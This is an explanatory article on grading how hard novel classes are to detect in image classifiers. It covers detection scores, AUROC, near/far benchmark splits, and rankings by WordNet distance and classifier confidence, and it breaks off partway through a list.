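# Grading how hard new classes are to detect by their distance from the training classes

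## How the detection of new classes is measured

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list of classes in its training data. ImageNet-1K, the training set of most classifiers in this field, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier trained on it must give every picture one of those 1,000 labels, even if none fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which overlaps with open-set recognition, means identifying pictures that belong to none of the training classes, so that a person or another program can deal with them.

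ImageNet-1K, for example, has a class for the monarch butterfly but none for the viceroy, a different species that looks almost the same apart from a black line across the hindwing. Any label a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K gives a viceroy photograph is therefore wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, found that every classifier they studied labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures "monarch".

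For such a classifier, the monarch is a training class and the viceroy is a novel class, one absent from the training labels. Whether a class is novel depends on the label list, so the viceroy would not be novel to a classifier trained on butterfly species. Ordinary tests include no novel classes because they assume that the test pictures come from the same classes as the training pictures and that no other classes exist. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

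A detector is a rule that gives each picture a score, which should be higher for training classes than for novel ones. The user picks a threshold, and the detector accepts pictures that score at or above it and flags the rest as novel. Raising the threshold flags more viceroys but also rejects more monarchs.

### Four common scores

Most detectors reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

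pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it has remained the standard one. They showed that it is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. But real digits tended to score higher than the noise, and a detector only needs the scores to rank them in that order.

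The maximum logit score is the classifier's largest raw output before softmax. Softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so a clear photograph of one dog breed can get a modest top probability if the label list contains several similar breeds. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit as the better baseline when there are many classes, because the number of classes does not affect it.

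ODIN still uses softmax, but it first divides every logit by a constant, the temperature. It also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the score of training-class pictures more than that of novel ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of training-class pictures, the baseline accepted 34.7% of the novel ones and ODIN accepted 4.3%.

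The KNN score (for "k nearest neighbours") uses the layer just before the logits, where the network represents each picture as a long list of numbers, its features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales these lists, as vectors, to equal length and measures how far a new picture lies from the k-th closest training picture. The detector flags a picture when that distance is large.

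### AUROC and the false positive rate

A detector has a different error rate at every threshold, which makes detectors hard to compare, so researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of training-class pictures accepted against the share of novel pictures accepted as the threshold moves across its full range. The area under it is the chance that a random picture of a training class scores higher than a random picture of a novel class. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

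Suppose three monarch photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two viceroy photographs score 0.7 and 0.3. The monarch scores higher in five of the six monarch–viceroy pairs, all except the pair with 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

The second common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, uses a single threshold. Liang and colleagues define the measure as the share of novel pictures that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of training-class pictures. A lower rate means better detection.

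Papers differ on which classes they call "positive". Liang and colleagues use the term for the training classes, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the most widely used benchmark suite in the field, use it for the novel ones. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but the false positive rate changes. When the novel classes are positive, it is the share of training-class pictures that a detector flags as novel when it catches 95% of the novel ones.

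### ImageNet, WordNet and CLIP

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of words that are synonyms in some context, and each ImageNet class corresponds to one synset. Synsets form a hierarchy. A more general term, such as "bear", is a hypernym of a more specific one, such as "brown bear", and the specific term is its hyponym.

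ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21K contains ImageNet-1K and has about 21,000 classes. Much of the work on graded difficulty draws its new classes from the roughly 20,000 that remain after removing the training classes. Some of these overlap with the training classes because ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy. For example, "brown bear" is an ImageNet-1K class and "bear" is an ImageNet-21K class, so a picture labeled "bear" may well show a brown bear. Galil and colleagues therefore remove every hypernym and hyponym of a training class before testing.

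CLIP is a different kind of model, trained on pairs of images and captions. It learns to represent both as lists of numbers in a shared embedding space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. To classify an image, one embeds the class names as text and picks the name closest to the image, so CLIP needs no training on the classes themselves. The same closeness can serve as a detection score, since an image far from all the class names is probably novel. For CLIP, however, "novel" means only that a class is missing from the list of names in use, because its training data may have included many images of that class, such as viceroys.

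### Changes of class and changes of appearance

A test picture can differ from the training pictures in class, which is called a semantic shift, or only in style, sharpness or resolution, which is called a covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog. Valdenegro-Toro uses drawings of dogs shown to a model trained on photographs.

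Researchers use separate test sets for covariate shift. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths each. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected pictures of the same 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues added such pictures to the training-class side of the test, so that a detector had to accept a cartoon dog and still flag a new animal, all current methods performed considerably worse.

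The two shifts are easy to confuse in an experiment. If the pictures of new classes come from a different source from the training pictures, a detector can separate them by image quality alone and appear to recognise the new classes. Zhang and colleagues left out two older test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artefacts made detection trivial.

### The near/far split

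Some novel classes are plainly harder to detect than others, and benchmarks acknowledge this by sorting their test sets into two groups. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K the usual arrangement is this:

| Group | Test set | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Near | SSB-Hard | 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes |
| Near | NINCO | 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes |
| Far | iNaturalist | 10,000 images of 110 plant species |
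| Far | Textures | images of patterns and surfaces, such as stripes |
| Far | OpenImage-O | a varied selection from the Open Images photo collection |

This arrangement is still in use. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the same five sets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) keeps them in the same two groups and adds two more, an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small greyscale images of clothing, and a group of synthetic images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares a new detector with ten others by their near, far and average figures.

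Studies often split test sets into near and far, but the rule for the split has varied. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in meaning, while far sets also show an obvious covariate shift. A gap between near and far scores could therefore come from the subject of the pictures, their appearance, or both. Valdenegro-Toro divides the sets by distance in feature space. Zhang and colleagues decided that ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for a split by meaning, so they split the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, calling the hard sets near and the easy ones far.

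That last choice is practical, but it makes "near classes are harder" true by construction. Where the same benchmark groups test sets by content, the far group can be harder to detect. When the training set is CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the near group consists of other everyday objects and the far group of digits, textures and scenes. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group, so it detects the far group less well. Some test sets have also moved between the groups. Valdenegro-Toro's table of common test sets, which follows the 2022 benchmark, lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near to ImageNet, but the 2023 version of the benchmark lists them as far.

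Even a crude split does show something. These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for the four scores above, all on the same ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| ODIN | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| KNN | 0.711 | 0.902 |

KNN is the best of the four methods on far data and the worst on near data. A single overall figure would have hidden this reversal, and splitting the data into only near and far may also hide differences within each group.

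### What an average cannot show

The answer follows from how AUROC works. Take a test set with n novel pictures in k classes, where class 1 has n₁ pictures, class 2 has n₂, and so on. Let A₁ be the AUROC for class 1 alone, measured against all the training-class pictures, of which there are m. Class 1 then takes part in m × n₁ pairs, and the training-class picture wins in m × n₁ × A₁ of them. Add up the wins over all the novel classes, divide by the total number of pairs, m × n, and m cancels:

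AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … + nₖAₖ) / n

The pooled AUROC is exactly the average of the per-class AUROCs, weighted by class size, provided that every novel class is compared with the same pool of training-class pictures. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove the same identity in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, where the groups are groups of people and the score predicts something like reoffending. If one splits both the novel and the training-class pictures into groups and compares them only within each group, the within-group AUROCs no longer average to the pooled AUROC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) addresses this problem.

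The overall false positive rate is also the average of the rates for each novel class if the threshold is set using the training-class pictures, because the same threshold then applies to every novel class.

A pooled AUROC is an average over all the novel pictures, so it doesn't show how much detection varies between classes. A value of 0.90 may mean that every novel class sits at 0.90, or that four fifths of the novel pictures come from classes the detector separates perfectly and it does no better than chance on the rest. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. Adding more pictures of a class that is hard to detect, such as viceroys, lowers the figure even though the detector has not changed.

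The way benchmarks combine test sets also affects how much each class counts. Zhang and colleagues compute the near score by averaging over test sets, so SSB-Hard, with 980 classes, counts as much as NINCO, with 64. A typical NINCO class therefore has about fifteen times as much influence on the final score as a typical SSB-Hard class.

Splitting the test data into near and far replaces one average with two, and the same thing can happen inside each half. Suppose we sort novel classes into four bands of equal size, from the farthest to the nearest, and test two invented detectors, P and Q:

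| | Band 1 (farthest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 (nearest) | "Far" (1–2) | "Near" (3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

P and Q have the same scores on a near/far benchmark and the same overall AUROC, 0.83, but they would perform quite differently in use. The near score of 0.70 describes Q fairly well, because Q is mediocre in both near bands and stays close to that score. It describes P poorly, because P scores 0.15 higher on the moderately similar classes in band 3 and 0.15 lower, almost at chance, on the most similar ones in band 4. P is therefore the better choice for someone who expects mostly band 3 classes, and Q is better for someone who expects mostly viceroys.

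A detector's error rate can vary widely from class to class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the NINCO dataset, reports the false positive rate for each of its 64 classes. The detector with the best average result, which measures distance in the feature space of a large network, wrongly accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for the training class "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels. For the same network, maximum logit beat maximum softmax probability on average, mainly because it did better on the easier classes. It had no advantage on the hard ones, which the average alone would not show.

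Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish each class's result along with the distribution of results over classes. This shows how much results vary between classes, but not how a class's result relates to its similarity to the training data. The individual results are also somewhat noisy, with about 90 pictures per class. A difficulty curve addresses both problems by grouping classes at similar levels of difficulty or distance and plotting detection performance against three or more of these levels in order. It requires a rule for ordering the classes, and for ImageNet the most obvious candidate is the WordNet hierarchy from which the classes came.

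## Ranking ImageNet-21K classes by WordNet distance

The simplest way to measure how far apart two classes are in WordNet is to count the links on the shortest path between them. Two dog breeds listed directly under the same term are two links apart, one up and one down. A dog breed and a truck are much farther apart, because the path between them goes up to a very general term, such as "object", and back down.

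Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used counts of this kind to build the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. They wanted a test in which only the meaning of the classes changes. In one older test, a classifier learns airplanes, cars, ships and trucks from one dataset and must then flag classes such as bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies from another. A good score on that test may only reflect covariate shift between the datasets. This is less likely in the ImageNet part of the new benchmark, because the training pictures and the novel pictures come from the same collection.

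### Easy and Hard classes

The novel classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, a version of ImageNet-21K without the smallest classes. It has about 11,000 classes, and about 10,000 remain after the removal of the ImageNet-1K classes. For each remaining class u, Vaze and colleagues count the links d(u, c) to every ImageNet-1K class c and add up the 1,000 results:

D(u) = d(u, c₁) + d(u, c₂) + … + d(u, c₁₀₀₀)

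They then sort the classes by D and choose 1,000 distant ones as "Easy" and 1,000 close ones as "Hard", with 50 test pictures per class. SSB-Hard, the larger of the two near test sets in the previous section's table, comes from the Hard classes.

Vaze and colleagues tested two detectors on a ResNet-50. One was the maximum logit. The other, ARPL+, learns a "reciprocal point" for each training class, which stands for everything that the class is not. A picture that lies far from one of these points gets a high score and so counts as known. The AUROCs were:

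| Detector | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.059 |
| ARPL+ | 0.793 | 0.740 | 0.053 |

Both detectors do worse on the Hard classes, as the ranking predicts. The two detectors differ by at most 0.012, so the choice of novel classes affects the result much more than the choice between these detectors.

Even on the Easy classes, the maximum logit scores only 0.787, which is much closer to its near score on the standard benchmark (0.765) than to its far score (0.896), although the two studies used different trained copies of ResNet-50. One likely reason the Easy score is below the far score is that the Easy pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, whereas the far sets come from elsewhere and may also look different.

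The ranking also doesn't account for other data a network was trained on. Some of the other models in the study, including a vision transformer, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before their training on ImageNet-1K. These models had already been trained on the Easy and Hard classes, even though their final label list didn't include them.

### Openness

Openness, the older measure of how difficult an open-set test is, depends only on the ratio of training classes to novel classes. By that measure, the Easy and Hard tests are equally difficult, since each has 1,000 training classes and 1,000 novel ones.

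Vaze and colleagues checked how much the number of classes matters by drawing novel classes at random, first 1,000 and then 10,000. The AUROC fell by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the gap between Easy and Hard.

The small drop follows from the averaging rule in the previous section, since a random 1,000 classes and a random 10,000 from the same pool differ in average AUROC only by chance. Adding classes lowers the score only if they are harder than those already in the test.

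### The sum and the nearest class

Summing the distances to all 1,000 training classes is one way to score a new class. Another is to use only the distance to the nearest training class. The two rules can rank new classes differently, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a classifier has ten training classes: nine kinds of vehicle and one breed of dog. The two new classes are another breed of dog and a kind of furniture.

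| Novel class | Steps to the known dog | Steps to each vehicle | Sum | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dog breed | 2 | 12 | 2 + 9 × 12 = 110 | 2 |
| New piece of furniture | 10 | 8 | 10 + 9 × 8 = 82 | 8 |

By the sum, the furniture is closer to the training classes. By the nearest class, the dog is closer.

The nine vehicles account for 108 of the new dog's 110 steps, so its close match with the known breed has almost no effect on the total. Adding more vehicles to the training set would put the new dog even further behind the furniture, although the set would still contain the breed it resembles.

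Depth in the hierarchy also affects the sum. If a novel class sits one level lower, its path to every training class outside its own branch is one step longer. With 1,000 training classes, that can add almost 1,000 to the total. Very specific classes therefore tend to look farther away than general ones. In the toy case, moving the furniture two levels down would raise its total by 20, to 102, which is still less than the dog's 110.

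The problem is milder where the training set has many relatives of the novel class. ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog breeds, and each lowers the total distance for a new breed. The total distance is least reliable for a class with one very similar training class and few other relatives. The viceroy is an example, because ImageNet-1K has the monarch but only a handful of other butterflies.

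The nearest-class rule better suits a detector that fails by mistaking a picture for one particular training class. The maximum logit and maximum softmax probability both use only the largest output, so a picture that strongly resembles one class gets a high score however little it resembles the other 999. With softmax, a lack of other similar classes makes the error worse. The classifier in the toy case would probably label the new dog as the known breed with high confidence, because the nine vehicle classes would get little of the probability. The sum would still rank this dog as easy to detect.

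Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, give some direct evidence for this. They use a simple nearest-class rule, counting a novel class as near if it shares a parent term with at least one training class. In one experiment they trained a network on 40 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, two from each of its 20 groups, and used the other 60 as near classes. They averaged the softmax output over the pictures of each novel class. The network gave relatively high probability to the related training class for near classes, but spread its probability over many classes for most far pictures. Pictures of textures were an exception, with much of their probability on "forest".

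The same study shows that a shared parent does not always predict difficulty. With the maximum softmax probability, the 60 near classes had an AUROC of 0.72, and four far sets (house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise) also averaged 0.72. In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on 200 ImageNet classes. This time the maximum softmax probability did follow the expected order:

| Novel pictures | Relation to the training classes | AUROC |
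|---|---|---|
| 200 other ImageNet classes | near | 0.775 |
| Food | far | 0.807 |
| Various objects | far | 0.831 |
| Scenes | far | 0.833 |

An energy-based detector, however, had an AUROC of 0.779 on the near classes and only 0.635 on food. The ReAct and OpenMax detectors also did worse on food than on the near classes. The far pictures come from other datasets, so the reversal may be due to their appearance as well as their subject.

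Vaze and colleagues themselves use the nearest-class rule in the bird-species part of their benchmark. Each species has a profile of 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They train on 100 species and rank the other 100 by how closely each matches its most similar training species. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the Easy birds and 0.793 on the harder ones. That gap of 0.090 is larger than the gap of 0.059 on ImageNet.

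That larger gap is weak evidence for the nearest-class rule. The bird ranking uses visible attributes instead of WordNet, and the authors chose among a million random combinations of 100 training species to make the novel species as hard as possible to detect. They did not report the ImageNet gap under the nearest-class rule.

Both rules leave open whether a new dog breed is a novel class. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats and is then shown a poodle. The poodle is novel if the two labels mean breeds, but not if they mean "dog" and "cat". Kim and colleagues likewise say that a classifier of dogs and cats need not flag new breeds, but a classifier of breeds should. But Valdenegro-Toro counts breeds missing from the training pictures as out of distribution even when the labels are just "dog" and "cat".

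ImageNet largely avoids this ambiguity because each label corresponds to a definite place in WordNet. But the nearest-class rule works only after the training classes' hypernyms and hyponyms are removed, because they would otherwise rank as the nearest novel classes.

### Lin similarity and five levels of distance

Path length treats every link as equally long. Lin similarity, which Dekang Lin proposed in 1998, also considers how specific the shared term is. Two classes whose closest shared term is a narrow one such as "spaniel" have more in common than two that share only a broad one such as "animal".

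The measure starts from the information content of a term c:

IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of all terms in the hierarchy that lie under c, including c itself. The root of the hierarchy has p = 1 and so an information content of 0, and narrower terms have higher values. The similarity of two classes is then:

sim(c₁, c₂) = 2 × IC(s) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂))

where s is the most specific term that covers both classes. The result runs from 0, when only the root covers both, to 1, when the classes are the same.

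For an example, take an invented hierarchy of 10,000 terms and use logarithms to base 10. A class with nothing below it has p = 1/10,000, so its information content is 4. For pairs of such classes:

| Pair | Shared term | Terms under it | IC of shared term | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spaniels | spaniel | 10 | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Two unrelated dog breeds | dog | 100 | 2 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
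| A dog and a bird | animal | 1,000 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| A dog and a truck | the root | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the two unrelated breeds are both listed directly under "dog", they are two links apart, just like the two spaniels. Lin similarity can distinguish the two pairs even though their path lengths are equal.

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues combined Lin similarity with the nearest-class rule, scoring each novel class by its highest similarity to any ImageNet-1K class. Before ranking, they removed every hypernym of a training class, classes with fewer than 782 pictures, everything under "person", 70 offensive or ambiguous terms, and any class with another candidate below it in WordNet.

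That left 5,146 classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues sorted them by similarity to ImageNet-1K and divided them into five levels of 1,000, with small gaps between levels. Level 1 is the most similar and level 5 the least.

The study used these levels to test how useful a network's features are for learning new classes. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet-1K and kept their features fixed. For each level, they trained a new linear classifier on labelled pictures of the level's 1,000 classes and measured how often it chose the right class. They did not test whether the original networks could detect that a class was new, so the study doesn't show whether the levels also work as a scale for detection.

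Distance also has opposite effects on the two tasks. A distant class should be easier to detect, because the classifier is less likely to confuse it with a training class, but harder to learn from fixed features, because the network learned those features from dissimilar classes.

All 31 models in the study were less accurate at each successive level. The table shows three of them on the first four levels. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, and DINO is a ResNet-50 trained without labels.

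| Model | ImageNet-1K | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| DINO | 74.8% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% |

Each level has the same number of classes, but difficulty does not increase by the same amount from one level to the next. Most of the performance loss comes at the early levels. ResNet-50 drops by 7.9 percentage points between ImageNet-1K and level 1, but by only 0.9 between levels 3 and 4.

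The levels also show where one model loses its lead over another. DeiT-S is 3.8 points ahead of ResNet-50 on the training classes, 1.1 ahead on level 1 and 0.3 ahead on level 2, and by level 4 it is slightly behind. DINO is a point behind ResNet-50 on the training classes but ahead from level 1 onwards.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also retrained a whole ResNet-50 on each level to check whether accuracy falls only because the classes in the later levels are harder to tell apart. The fixed features fell further behind the retrained network as the levels became more distant, so distance from the training classes seems to matter.

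As an automatic alternative to WordNet, they also ranked the same 5,000 classes by the similarity of their names and descriptions, using word embeddings learned from Wikipedia. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less across these levels than across the WordNet levels, especially in the last three. They suggest that WordNet, which experts built by hand, captures similarity better than the embeddings do. That conclusion is reasonable for predicting how well features transfer, but the experiment does not show which ranking would better predict how hard a class is to detect.

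### Sorting objects by their similarity to scenes

Researchers can also use WordNet distance to decide which classes count as novel. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) did this in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a set of pictures in 365 scene classes such as "bedroom" and "campsite".

A common test for such a classifier treats ImageNet pictures as novel, except those from classes that appear in both datasets. Recalcati and colleagues object that many of the resulting "errors" are good answers. For example, the classifier labels an ImageNet picture of a mountain tent "campsite" and a picture of an alp "mountain". A user tagging photographs would have no reason to reject either label.

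They therefore matched the Places365 labels to WordNet terms, partly by hand, and computed how similar each ImageNet class is to the Places365 classes. Their score averages three measures based on paths in WordNet: inverse path length, Leacock–Chodorow similarity and Wu–Palmer similarity. The last two also account for depth. ImageNet classes above a chosen similarity threshold count as known, and the rest as novel. They used three thresholds to make three datasets, in which 56, 90 and 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes count as known.

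The researchers also made two datasets by hand. They judged 356 ImageNet classes to be known, including objects that people typically associate with a scene. They added pictures from SUN397, another scene collection, and graded its classes from 0 (the same label as in Places365) to 3 (unrelated). Classes graded 0 or 1 count as known in the stricter dataset, and those graded 2 also count in the looser one.

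They compared six detectors, four of which appear below. The other two are omitted because temperature scaling alone gave the same AUROCs as the maximum logit, and a variant of ODIN gave almost the same AUROCs as ODIN. OODL is a separate one-class support vector machine that learns the boundary of the known data from the classifier's internal features.

| Test set | Max. softmax | Max. logit | ODIN | OODL |
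|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers as novel | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet as novel, without shared classes | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| WordNet, 56 ImageNet classes known | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.648 | 0.709 |
| WordNet, 90 known | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| WordNet, 140 known | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| By hand, stricter | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| By hand, looser | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.684 |

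OODL has the highest AUROC on the first five test sets and the lowest on the two hand-labelled ones. Judging by AUROC, a researcher would choose OODL if they used only the WordNet datasets, but the maximum logit if they used only the hand-labelled ones. The choice also depends on the measure, since the maximum logit has a slightly better false positive rate than OODL on all three WordNet datasets.

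Recalcati and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The boundary OODL must learn may become too complicated when the known images are of many kinds. The hand labels may also match the classifier's biases, for instance about which animals belong in which scenes, and so favor detectors that rely on the classifier's output.

The three WordNet rows do not form a difficulty curve, because both the known and the novel classes change from row to row. As more ImageNet classes count as known, the remaining novel classes are on average farther from the scenes, which should make detection easier, but every score falls. This is probably because the known classes now include ImageNet pictures of objects, which the scene classifier never trained on and to which it tends to give low scores.

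By a rough calculation, the known ImageNet pictures alone have an AUROC of about 0.57 with the maximum logit. In the dataset with 140 known ImageNet classes, 18,250 of the 25,250 known pictures come from Places365 and 7,000 from ImageNet. The total AUROC of 0.663 is an average over these two groups, weighted by their size. The estimate assumes that the Places365 pictures still have an AUROC of 0.698, as they did when they were the only known pictures. At an AUROC of 0.57, the detector hardly separates objects near the scenes in WordNet from those far away.

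### Look-alikes and uneven links

One problem in the Places365 study is that WordNet paths follow only "is a kind of" relations. A bed is a kind of furniture and a bedroom is a kind of room, so the two are far apart, even though nearly every picture of a bedroom shows a bed. Recalcati and colleagues found many such links in the classifier's output. For example, it often labelled land animals "veterinarian office" and sea creatures "deep ocean". The usual WordNet similarity measures barely reflect these connections.

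WordNet also doesn't record what things look like. The scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes "bank vault", which the researchers attributed to their round shape. A tower has little to do with a bank vault in meaning, so a WordNet ranking would treat towers as easy to detect. The previous section's donuts, which classifiers mistook for bagels, are a milder example, since WordNet lists donuts among cakes and bagels among breads.

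Classes that are close in WordNet can also look very different. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the can opener is a near class for the plunger because both are hand tools, but few people would confuse pictures of the two.

These examples also show that the same small number of links can separate two tools that differ greatly in shape and use, or two dog breeds that differ only slightly in coat or size. Lin similarity partly corrects for this by counting the terms under each heading. It therefore depends on how finely WordNet divides a subject, which may not match how much the subject's members differ in appearance.

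Vaze and colleagues had a similar problem with cars, which they graded by name. Two cars of the same make, model and type but from different years count as a hard pair, whether or not the manufacturer changed the design. They call the car levels the most troublesome to define, because the order of the names may not match how similar the cars look.

A WordNet ranking is also the same for every classifier with the same training classes, although those classifiers may confuse different things. To account for this, the ranking has to use the output of the classifier being tested.

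## Ranking ImageNet-21K classes by one model's own confidence

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's own mistakes to find pictures of new classes that are hard to detect. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining pictures, and kept those that it assigned to a training class with high confidence. Graduate students then selected the visually clear ones by hand to produce ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures. Some show Tyrannosaurus, which looks similar to the training class "triceratops".

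ResNet-50 detects these pictures no better than chance. Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, comparing the 2,000 novel pictures with validation pictures from 200 training classes. Chance on this measure equals the share of novel pictures in the test, about 16.7%. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, ResNet-50 reached 16.2%, the deeper ResNet-152 reached 18.0%, and DeiT-B, a vision transformer, reached 24.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the pictures also fool networks that weren't used to select them.

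Galil and colleagues object that ImageNet-O has only one level of difficulty. An entertainment app may only need to flag moderately hard classes, while a medical system may have to catch the hardest ones. They also object that its pictures were judged hard using only one network and one score, ResNet-50 with softmax. When they tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well.

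Both findings can be true. ResNet-50 may be wrongly confident about a picture because the picture resembles a training class, in which case other networks will probably be wrongly confident too, or because of a quirk in ResNet-50's training. Selecting pictures by ResNet-50's confidence collects both kinds, and other networks have trouble mainly with the first. ImageNet-O is therefore hard for many networks but especially hard for ResNet-50, which makes it a poor test for comparing ResNet-50 with other networks.

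### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already used classifiers' predictions to measure difficulty on a continuous scale. They trained several classifiers on the training classes and the novel classes together, then measured how much probability these classifiers assigned to the training classes for new pictures of a novel class.

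With N classifiers, the average probability that picture x belongs to class k is:

cₖ(x) = (p₁(k | x) + p₂(k | x) + … + p_N(k | x)) / N

The confusion log probability (CLP) of a set D of novel pictures adds this up over all the training classes, averages over the pictures and takes the logarithm:

CLP(D) = log( (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in training classes} cₖ(x) )

The value reaches its maximum, 0, when the classifiers put all their probability on the training classes. The further it falls below 0, the easier the novel class is to tell apart from them.

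Winkens and colleagues trained five ResNet-34 networks on 486 classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, scenes and random noise. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the CIFAR-100 class "leopard" has a CLP of −1.93, or an average probability of about 14.5%, while "oak tree" has a CLP of −5.34, or about 0.5%. The difference makes sense because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no trees.

They then plotted the AUROC for each CIFAR-100 class against its CLP. Their own method, contrastive training, teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture and to keep all other pictures apart. In the plot, it improved detection across the whole scale, with the largest gain, 18 points of AUROC, on pictures with a CLP between −5 and 0.

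The scale is less reliable at the far end. The five networks classify scenes, house numbers and noise almost perfectly, so the order of these sets depends on differences between tiny probabilities. Winkens and colleagues point out that this order is only as reliable as the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty.

The values also depend on how they are calculated. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, used three ResNet-18 networks and calculated a separate value for each training class instead of one total. This lowers the values most when there are many training classes. If the probability is split evenly, each value is below the total by log 10 ≈ 2.3 with ten training classes and by log 100 ≈ 4.6 with a hundred. Keshtmand and colleagues chose a cut-off of −6.5 by hand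 to sort pairs of datasets into near, far and mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, they classify the pair as mixed, while Winkens and colleagues classify it as near. These labels are reversed when CIFAR-10 is the training set and CIFAR-100 is the novel one.

CLP gives every detector the same ranking because it uses classifiers separate from the one under test. Those classifiers were also trained on the novel classes, so CLP measures how hard it is for a network trained on both leopards and cats to tell them apart. A detector, however, has to work with a network that was never trained on the class "leopard".

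### Building eleven severity levels

Galil and colleagues use the tested classifier's own confidence to rank whole ImageNet-21K classes instead of picking individual images. They repeat the procedure for each classifier, so that no classifier is tested on a benchmark designed around another.

They start with ImageNet-21K and remove the training classes along with their hypernyms and hyponyms. They then remove three more groups:

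- classes that form part of a training-class object or contain one, such as "pool table", because most pictures of a pool table also show the training class "pool ball"
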